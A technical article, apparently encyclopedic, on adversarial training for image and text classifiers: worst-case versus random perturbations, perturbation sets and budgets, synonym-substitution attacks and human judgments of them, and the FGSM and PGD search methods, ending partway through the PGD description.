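# Adversarial training against structured and worst-case perturbations in image and text classifiers

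## Random noise and worst-case changes to an input

Adversarial training fits a classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change its label. During training, an algorithm makes the permitted change to each input that most worsens the classifier's current prediction. The classifier then trains on the altered input with its original, correct label. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after finding in 2013 that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an accurate network mislabel a picture. They later applied it to text.

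Adding random noise to the training inputs takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs no search for harmful changes, but it protects a classifier far less, even when the noise is as large as the attacker's changes or larger. The reason has little to do with neural networks in particular. When an input has thousands of dimensions, very few of the possible changes of a given size do a classifier much harm, and random sampling almost never finds them.

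### Inputs, losses and budgets

An image classifier takes a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. The classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. Its adjustable parameters, or weights, θ determine how it turns x into scores. A loss function L(θ, x, y) returns one number, which is high when the correct label y gets a low score.

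Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ and moves θ a short step against it. The same calculation can yield the gradient with respect to the input x. Each entry of that gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one input value increases. An attacker who has the weights can therefore hold θ fixed and change x in the direction that increases the loss.

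A perturbation δ is a change to the input that should leave its correct label the same, so that the classifier receives x + δ in place of x. The perturbation set S contains every change the attacker may make, and the worst-case perturbation is the member of S that gives the highest loss. A single number, the budget ε, usually limits the size of the change. Most work on images measures that size with one of four norms:

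| Norm | What it measures | What a budget permits |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any one value | every value may move, each by at most ε |
| L2 | the Euclidean length of the change | many values may move a little, or a few a lot |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | a fixed total, shared out in any way |
| L0 | the number of values that differ (not strictly a norm) | a few values may move by any amount |

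Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that an attacker has altered in this way. They found them with a slow numerical search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they mixed a constantly refreshed pool of the results into the training data of a small digit classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step that takes the sign of each entry of the input gradient and multiplies it by ε. This reduced the computation enough to make adversarial training practical for ordinary use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure as a single optimisation problem. For the inner part, they used projected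 gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step many times and returns to the perturbation set after each one. Their formulation is still the textbook definition, for instance in Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*.

### A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier has two labels and takes 10,000 input values, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score wᵀx + b, where every weight in w is either +0.01 or −0.01, and outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. One correctly classified input has a score of 1, which is its margin, and an attacker may change each of its values by at most ε = 0.03.

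The attacker lowers the score most by subtracting 0.03 from every value that has a positive weight and adding 0.03 to every value that has a negative weight. Each of the 10,000 changes reduces the score by 0.0003, so the score falls by 3, from 1 to −2, and the label flips. In symbols, the shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ε is the size of each change, 0.03, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, 100.

If every change still has size 0.03 but a random sign, each contribution still has size 0.0003, but the contributions mostly cancel. The total shift has mean zero and a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, which equals ε‖w‖₂ because the Euclidean length of w is 1. To flip the label, a random draw would have to land 33 standard deviations from the mean, which is too unlikely to ever happen in practice.

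Both changes move every value by the same amount and have the same length, but the worst-case change shifts the score 100 times further than the random one typically does. This factor is the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which equals √d here because all the weights are equally large. In general, it ranges from 1, for a classifier that relies on a single input value, to √d. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the worst shift is εmn, which grows with n even though the limit ε on the change to each value stays fixed.

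For other norms, Hölder's inequality implies that an attacker with a budget of ε in the Lp norm can shift a linear score by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example, an L2 budget of ε can shift the score by up to ε, and an L1 budget of ε by up to only 0.01ε. An L0 budget limits how many values the attacker can change. If each can move by a full unit, the attacker needs to change 100 of them, one per cent of the input, to bring the score to zero.

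Real classifiers show the same gap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images and 99% of images that the sign step had changed with ε = 0.25. Szegedy and colleagues directly compared adversarial changes with noise on two small neural networks for MNIST. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel made the networks misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused about 5% errors. At a standard deviation of 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, the networks still classified about half the noisy images correctly.

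A classifier can be highly accurate and still be vulnerable to small worst-case changes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), who first proved the √d gap for linear classifiers, built a toy task to show why in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the vertical class and darker by *a* in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy by adding up the pixels, without using the line's orientation. Shifting every pixel by *a* then flips its prediction, and no linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust in this task.

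### Curved decision boundaries

Neural networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, is false if taken literally. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's output changes slope along a line through input space. It found more of these changes along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions, so an image and its adversarial version do not sit in one linear region.

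The √d gap survives this, because it needs only a nearly flat decision boundary, the surface on which two labels tie. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version for curved boundaries. Let ‖r*‖ be the L2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Then pick m random directions and let the attacker combine them freely but use no others; the shortest successful change is now ‖r_S*‖. With m = 1 the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, and with m = d the attack is a full worst-case search. The theorem places the cases in between:

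$$0.875\,\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\| \;\le\; \|r_S^*\| \;\le\; 1.45\,\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|$$

The bound holds with high probability over the choice of directions. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on the number of directions, m, and on the accepted failure probability, but not on d. With 250 or more directions, they lie between 0.8 and 1.3. The interval is necessarily much wider for a single direction, because a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

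This result assumes that the boundary with each nearby class is smooth and that its curvature κ (one over the radius of the largest ball that fits against it everywhere, on both sides) satisfies κ‖r‖ ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d), where ‖r‖ is the distance to that boundary. A rough calculation for m = 1 shows where the d comes from. A random line meets a flat boundary at a distance of about √d‖r‖. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from the flat surface by about d‖r‖²/(2R). The flat estimate is good only if this bend is small compared with ‖r‖, so R must exceed ‖r‖ by a factor on the order of d, which is a severe requirement for a photograph with 150,000 values.

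Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. κ is hard to measure directly in high dimensions, so they estimated it from two-dimensional slices. The decision boundary looked close to flat in these slices except where the regions of several classes met, and the estimates met the condition for m around d/1,000. The evidence is therefore strong for random subspaces but weaker for a single random direction.

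Cases between random noise and worst-case changes matter for structured perturbations, whose form follows a rule. An attacker confined to a random one per cent of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, and that can still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and found one that changed a network's label while the picture looked the same. Those directions are not random, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. Optimised perturbations also do more harm than random ones when they take the form of snow or fog drawn over a photograph, or strings of tokens appended to a text.

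### The two training objectives

Training on noise and training on worst-case perturbations differ by one operation. Noise training minimises an average over random changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \text{noise}}\big[\,L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum where the inner average was:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

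If the second objective is close to zero, no permitted change does much damage to a typical input, but a low value of the first objective doesn't guarantee this. In the linear example, with the usual logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), the unaltered input has a loss of 0.313. Random changes of ±0.03 raise the average loss by less than 0.0001, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. The worst such change raises the loss to 2.13. A training algorithm that minimizes the average loss under random noise therefore has almost no added loss to reduce.

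Goodfellow and colleagues ran the control experiment on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by the sign step. The error rate was 86.2% after training with a random ±ε on every pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after adversarial training. The last figure overstates the method's robustness, since Mądry and colleagues later found that training on single steps with a large budget can leave a network with no defence against PGD. Noise training gave little or no protection even against the sign step, which is a weaker attack than PGD.

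### Why the gradient at the worst point can train the model

The min–max objective requires the gradient of a maximum, and the maximum itself shifts as θ changes. In practice, training code runs the search, freezes the perturbation it finds, and takes an ordinary gradient step on x + δ as if that were a normal training example. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives the justification. Suppose S is compact, the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that gradient varies continuously. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

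$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

The δ that maximizes the loss changes with θ, but near a maximum a small change in δ has no first-order effect on the loss, so one can ignore this change.

Neural networks break these assumptions in several ways. Components such as ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks occupy no volume, so training will practically never land on one. PGD also finds local maxima and may miss the global one. To address this, Mądry and colleagues applied the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. This guarantees progress against perturbations in that region, but not against all of S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives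 a case where a wrong inner solution has zero gradient, so training stops even though the true worst case could still improve.

A deeper problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser, if it is not zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) showed by counterexample that this is wrong. By the theorem, the worst-case loss in a tie changes at the rate of whichever perturbation's loss rises fastest. If two equally damaging perturbations have gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) in a two-parameter model, a step against (2, 1) lowers the loss on the first but raises it on the second, so the maximum goes up, however small the step. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both. Latorre and colleagues proposed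 collecting several adversarial versions of the same input and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looking for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

Training examples may also interfere with one another. *AT-Field* (2026) proves that examples in different batches can make the parameters cycle, so even the training loss may not converge.

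Despite these problems, training on the worst point found works in practice, though the case for it is mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily throughout training. Latorre and colleagues reported that plain PGD training still beat their corrected method on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a very common design, and added that current theory cannot explain why.

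### Adversarial examples as ordinary errors in noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) pointed out that classifiers do make errors in random noise, and that the rate of those errors roughly predicts how close the nearest adversarial example will be. This connects noise to worst-case changes, which have so far been treated as a separate danger.

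Their argument also begins with a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value to an image x₀. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that component is a one-dimensional Gaussian with the same σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies lands on the wrong side, the distance from x₀ to the nearest error must be

$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

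where E is the set of misclassified points and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. The dimension does not appear in the formula. It does determine how far away the noisy copies are: a typical one lies at σ√d, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54. One error in a hundred at distance 5.54 thus implies an error more than twenty times closer.

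Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For each test image, they found the σ that produced 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images fell close to the line for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this line, and its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise would predict.

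They also used a bound that does not assume a flat boundary. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half in the noise around an image, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No classifier can therefore keep its noisy inputs far from errors while still making a noticeable number of errors in that noise. The bound does not apply directly to the clean image, for which the evidence is the measured fit to the line.

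This follows from the same geometry as the √d gap. Fawzi and colleagues use the input's distance to the boundary to calculate how much noise a classifier tolerates, while Ford and colleagues calculate that distance from the error rate under noise. In the linear example, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.43 gives 1% errors. The formula then correctly puts the boundary at an L2 distance of 1, while the noisy copies lie about 43 from the original input.

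The example also shows why noise training eventually stops helping. To double the distance to the boundary, the error rate at σ = 0.43 would have to fall from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million. Long before that point, random draws stop producing errors the classifier could learn from, whereas a search finds them directly. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with σ = 0.6, keeping worst-case L2 distances above 5 would take an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Real networks have far higher error rates. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained on noise with σ = 0.15, reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images.

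Ford and colleagues found that training on random noise moderately improved robustness to small worst-case changes, though adversarial training improved it more. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, an ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy, an adversarially trained one 80.9%, and one trained on mild noise 81.2%. Noise training therefore did as well as adversarial training on ordinary image corruptions, and it takes less computation.

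Adversarial training and noise training both lowered accuracy on some corruptions in the same benchmark. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training. Heavy fog also lowered accuracy with both methods. Robustness to worst-case changes does not always bring robustness to random noise. The adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released classified 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The first layer of the adversarially trained network had become a set of brightness thresholds, which block small changes to dark pixels but do little against larger ones.

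## Choosing the changes a classifier must withstand

So far, the perturbation set S has contained additive changes of limited size. But someone who wants to get a picture past a filter can also tilt it or cover part of it with a sticker, and adding 0.03 to a word has no meaning at all. One template covers all of these cases:

$$x' = T(x;\,\varphi), \qquad \varphi \in \Phi$$

T is a fixed procedure for altering an input, φ contains the settings that the attacker controls, and Φ is the set of allowed settings. The inner step of adversarial training searches Φ for the φ with the highest loss L(θ, T(x; φ), y). Whoever trains the classifier must choose T and Φ before training. Training gives the original label y to any input that T can produce with settings in Φ, so the choice is a bad one if some of those inputs deserve a different label.

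### Perturbation sets for images and text

Additive noise is the simplest case: φ is the change δ itself, T(x; δ) = x + δ, and Φ is the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In a warp, φ gives a displacement for every pixel position u, and each pixel takes its colour from the displaced position, so x′(u) = x(u + φ(u)). A rotation is a warp in which one angle determines all the displacements. Turning a picture by ten degrees can change many pixel values by far more than any usual ε, although the attacker has chosen only one number. For a patch, let m be 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel:

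$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\varphi$$

The attacker may paint anything inside the patch and nothing outside it.

For word swaps, φ lists the word chosen at each changeable position. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives each of these positions its own list of candidate words, including the original. Φ contains every way of picking one word per list, and a budget r can cap the number of words that differ from the original text. A text with 20 changeable words and ten alternatives for each has 11²⁰ possible versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰, but a cap of three swaps reduces this to about 1.16 million. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes other word-level edits in the same way. For reordering, φ is the new word order; for insertion, a list of positions and new words; and for deletion, a list of positions.

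These are the main sets for images:

| Set | What is free | What is limited | Whom it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lp ball | every pixel value | the norm of the change | someone who edits a digital file and wants nobody to notice |
| Sparse pixels | the position and colour of a few pixels | how many pixels change | someone who can alter only a few points; also faulty sensor pixels |
| Patch | everything inside the patch, often its position too | its area and shape | someone who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign |
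| Rotation or flow warp | an angle and a shift, or a displacement for each pixel | the size of the movement, and how abruptly it varies between neighbouring pixels | someone who tilts or stretches a banned picture before uploading it |
| Colour shift | one rule that maps old colours to new ones | how far any colour moves | someone who applies a photo filter or changes the lighting |
| Compression-space change | the coefficients that a JPEG file stores | the change to each coefficient | someone who uploads to a site that compresses images |
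| Simulated weather | where the snow or fog appears | its density | usually nobody: it models bad luck with the weather |
| Shared perturbation | one δ that must work on many images | the norm of δ | someone who cannot compute a new change for each image, as with a film over a camera lens |

Lp balls are the most common choice largely because they are easy to define and search, but few real attackers would stay within one. Physical attackers face other limits. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes printed patches and eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. Unlike changes to a digital file, such objects have to keep working when the lighting or viewing angle changes.

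An unusual norm can also give the change a particular structure. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, treat the change as a matrix and limit the sum of its singular values. This favours changes that are made from a few simple patterns and look like blurring. They could confine the blur to one object by setting separate limits for different groups of pixels.

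Text attackers have a different list of options. A token here is a word or a piece of a word.

| Set | What is free | What is limited | Whom it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | which letters to swap, add or drop | the number of edits | someone who misspells insults to get past a filter |
| Synonym swaps | which words to replace, and with which candidates | the candidate lists and the number of swaps | someone who rewords a false claim but needs readers to understand it |
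| Insertions and deletions | the positions, and any new words | the number of words added or removed | a spammer who pads a message with harmless words |
| Appended tokens | every token in an added string | the string's length and position | someone who doesn't mind if part of the text is gibberish |
| Paraphrases | the entire wording | the meaning, which a person or another model must judge | someone with a rewriting tool |

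Zhang and colleagues note that a spell checker can undo many character edits. Whether an edit must look natural depends on the attacker. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example of people who download an illegal copy of a document. These people know that someone altered the file to evade detection, but don't care as long as they can read it.

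### Setting the budget

A budget should be small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label and large enough to cover what an attacker would do. For images, researchers have mostly judged this by eye. With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the usual L∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. Any budget below ε*(x) is safe for that input, but many harmless changes are larger than ε*(x) because norms are a poor measure of what people see. In one ImageNet example, a change with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. Training with a budget below 19 doesn't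 protect against imperceptible changes of that length, while training with a budget above 19 pushes the classifier to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

A distance measure that always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would solve this problem, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. With such a measure, a classifier could label every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

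Training against too small a perturbation set gives robustness with little practical value. A sticker can change pixel values by almost their full range, so robustness at 8/255 is no evidence that a classifier will withstand one. Robustness also tends not to extend beyond the chosen set. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an MNIST network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. Changing the form of the perturbation can have the same effect as enlarging it. Kazemi and colleagues brought the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier close to zero using perturbations with half the L2 norm of those from attacks such as PGD.

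### Training a classifier to ignore real differences

If the budget exceeds ε*(x), the perturbation set around a picture of a 3 may include pictures that people read as a 5, and adversarial training trains the classifier to label them all 3. Tramèr and colleagues call the resulting errors invariance adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same.

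They constructed such examples for MNIST without using any classifier. For each test digit, their program found the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. In the L0 version, it then grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried copying some of the clusters onto the test digit. The successful examples differed from the original digits in 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

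Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label:

| Allowed change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even the standard MNIST perturbation budget of 0.3 is therefore too large for many digit images. The labellers were reliable, since all of them agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images.

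The developers of one classifier had proved that, for 87% of test images, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct prediction. On the 100 program-made examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labellers only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the same prediction even when the change alters the image's correct label.

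An undefended network agreed with people more often than a defended one when changes to an image altered the label people gave it. On such changes, made by a program at a size of 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% robust accuracy at the same budget by the usual measure, agreed 8% of the time. These percentages come from a small number of images, but a second experiment gave a similar result. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with PGD, larger training budgets led to lower agreement with people. Even a network trained at 0.2 agreed less often than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more, although its robustness did not extend to changes that large.

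A toy task shows why accuracy on a standard test set doesn't reveal the problem. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½. A second feature x₂, which is +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general, but it matches the label in nearly all of the collected data because someone has filtered out the unusual inputs. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has almost perfect robust accuracy on the data, even though it ignores the feature that defines the label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play a similar role. It helps to identify an 8 among these tidy, centred digits, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not destroy that signal.

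Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

In 2020, no training method made photograph classifiers robust enough to show the effect clearly, but some perturbation budgets were already questionable. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, while other researchers were trying to train classifiers to withstand changes of 32/255.

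### How antonyms get into synonym lists

In text, swapping a single word can reverse the correct label, so limiting the number of swaps does little to preserve it. Much depends on the list of allowed replacements for each word. Many attacks build these lists from embeddings, the vectors a text model uses to represent words, and treat a word's nearest neighbours as its synonyms.

Word embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings: "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that picks substitutes from this list could change the complaint "The rooms are expensive" to "The rooms are inexpensive". Adversarial training would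 then teach the classifier that the second sentence is also a complaint.

Mrkšić and colleagues' remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts word vectors after they have been trained. It pushes known antonyms apart until they are at right angles and pulls known synonyms together, while keeping other words near their old neighbours. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, it removed both opposites from the neighbours of "expensive".

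Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined lists of 30 candidate substitutes for words that an attack had replaced in news articles. They checked the candidates against WordNet, a database of word senses, synonyms and antonyms. Lists from counter-fitted word embeddings contained no antonyms. Lists from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context, averaged 0.06 to 0.09 antonyms each, since an opposite usually fits the context too. The counter-fitted lists averaged only 0.22 synonyms that fitted the word's sense in the sentence. About 27 of the 30 candidates were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the word. Chiang and Lee consider most of these unrelated to the original word, but they did not ask people to rate them.

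A synonym taken straight from WordNet may not fit the sentence, because most words have several senses. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, and found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% matched a different sense. A program assigned the senses, so some of the mismatches may be its errors.

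Even with counter-fitting, an attack can replace a word with its near-opposite. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that uses counter-fitted embeddings. Morris and colleagues show that it changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" in a film review to "terribly jointed portrayals". TextFooler also measures the similarity between embeddings of the text before and after a swap, but Chiang and Lee found that antonyms lowered this similarity about as much as synonyms did, so no threshold could separate the two.

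### Whether people read the altered text the same way

*Is BERT Really Robust?* included its own human check of TextFooler. Judges rated how similar the altered texts were to the originals, and the average was 0.91 out of 1 for 100 film reviews and 0.86 for 100 examples from a reasoning task. Morris and colleagues suspected that people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, regardless of meaning. They asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts per attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

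They then used people's ratings to set limits on the changes. Raters agreed on average that meaning survived when swapped words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and whole texts at least 0.98. With these limits and a grammar checker, TextFooler's average rating rose to about 4, while its attack success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Much of the reason these classifiers had seemed fragile was that the earlier limits were loose. The new limits may be too tight, though. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) object in *BERT is Robust!* that they exclude many swaps that people accept at lower similarity.

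Hauser and colleagues asked people whether individual word swaps preserved a text's meaning, using 100 swaps in context from each of four attacks. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps reached an average rating of "somewhat agree". An attack usually changes several words, and they counted it as valid only if every swap was valid. If a share p of swaps is valid and the swaps are independent, a text with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ, or 1.4% for three swaps at p = 0.24. Averaging over the number of swaps, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks change the meaning. This estimate is based on ratings of single swaps, not complete texts.

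The largest study asked about labels as well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people more than 3,000 original and altered reviews, using nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of originals, so the attacks cost about 17 percentage points. They also suspected a computer's hand in 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. Four of the attacks appear in both studies:

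| Attack | Source of new words | Single swaps that keep the meaning | Texts that keep their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 3% | 55.4% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order. The columns can differ widely without contradicting each other, because a review can become clumsy or lose a detail and still be plainly negative. Adversarial training requires only that the label stay correct, so TextFooler's examples are much better training data than Hauser and colleagues' estimate suggests. BAE's examples are not, because with two labels, chance alone gives 50%. An attacker who wants to spread a particular claim must also preserve the meaning.

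Dyrmishi and colleagues used only reviews of up to 50 words, and rewording is less likely to change sentiment than many other labels. For example, changing one word can change whether a factual claim is true. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a human check of altered fact-checking texts in which 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This was the worst result in that round of a competition, and 96% of the texts were altered to fool an adversarially trained classifier, which may have required larger changes.

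Results from 2026 are more favourable, but these studies used easier changes or easier questions. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three annotators checked 300 pairs of texts from attacks on detectors of AI-written text and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and on topic, though a rewrite can stay on topic and still change the text's claims. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems by fixed rules, and three experts checked 500 of them. One rule, which added steps, left the final answer unchanged in 99.2% of cases. Word-level changes remain harder to control. In *perturber* (2026), a language model judged that all formatting changes kept the meaning, compared with 74% of word-level changes.

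## Finding the worst change to an image

Adversarial training needs a new damaging perturbation each time it uses a training image, so the search has to be quick. A test of the finished classifier can and should take longer, because a weak search may miss a harmful change in an image's perturbation set. Most searches on images follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They differ in how many gradients they compute, which quantity they maximise and how they keep the change within the perturbation set.

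### One step along the gradient

For a small change δ, the loss is close to a linear function:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top\delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Only the term gᵀδ depends on the change. This is the same problem as for the linear classifier, with the gradient g in place of the weights w, so a budget of ε in the Lp norm can raise the estimate by at most ε‖g‖_q, where the Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. The best step is ε sign(g) for an L∞ budget and εg/‖g‖₂ for an L2 budget. For an L1 budget, the best step changes only the value whose gradient is largest in magnitude. If g is (3, −1, 0.5), the three steps raise the linear estimate by 4.5ε, 3.2ε and 3ε respectively.

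The L∞ step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one forward pass through the classifier to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. No other search takes as little compute, and for logistic regression it finds the exact worst case. For neural networks it only approximates the worst case, but it works well against undefended models. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87% of images after a step of 0.1 on inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, and it gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

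The linear estimate becomes inaccurate when the loss curves within the budget. Suppose the attacker can change a single number δ, with |δ| ≤ 1, and the loss changes by δ − 2δ². At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM takes a full step to δ = 1, where the loss has fallen by 1 and the input is easier to classify. A step of 0.25 would have reached the maximum, where the slope 1 − 4δ is zero and the loss has risen by 0.125.

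### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one. (The name refers to descent on the negative loss. The loss itself goes up.) For an L∞ budget and pixel values between 0 and 1, it works like this:

1. Start from a random δ in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ, where α is the step size.
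4. Project δ back onto the set, by clipping each entry δᵢ so that it lies between −ε and ε and xᵢ + δᵢ lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points, and keep the δ with the highest loss.

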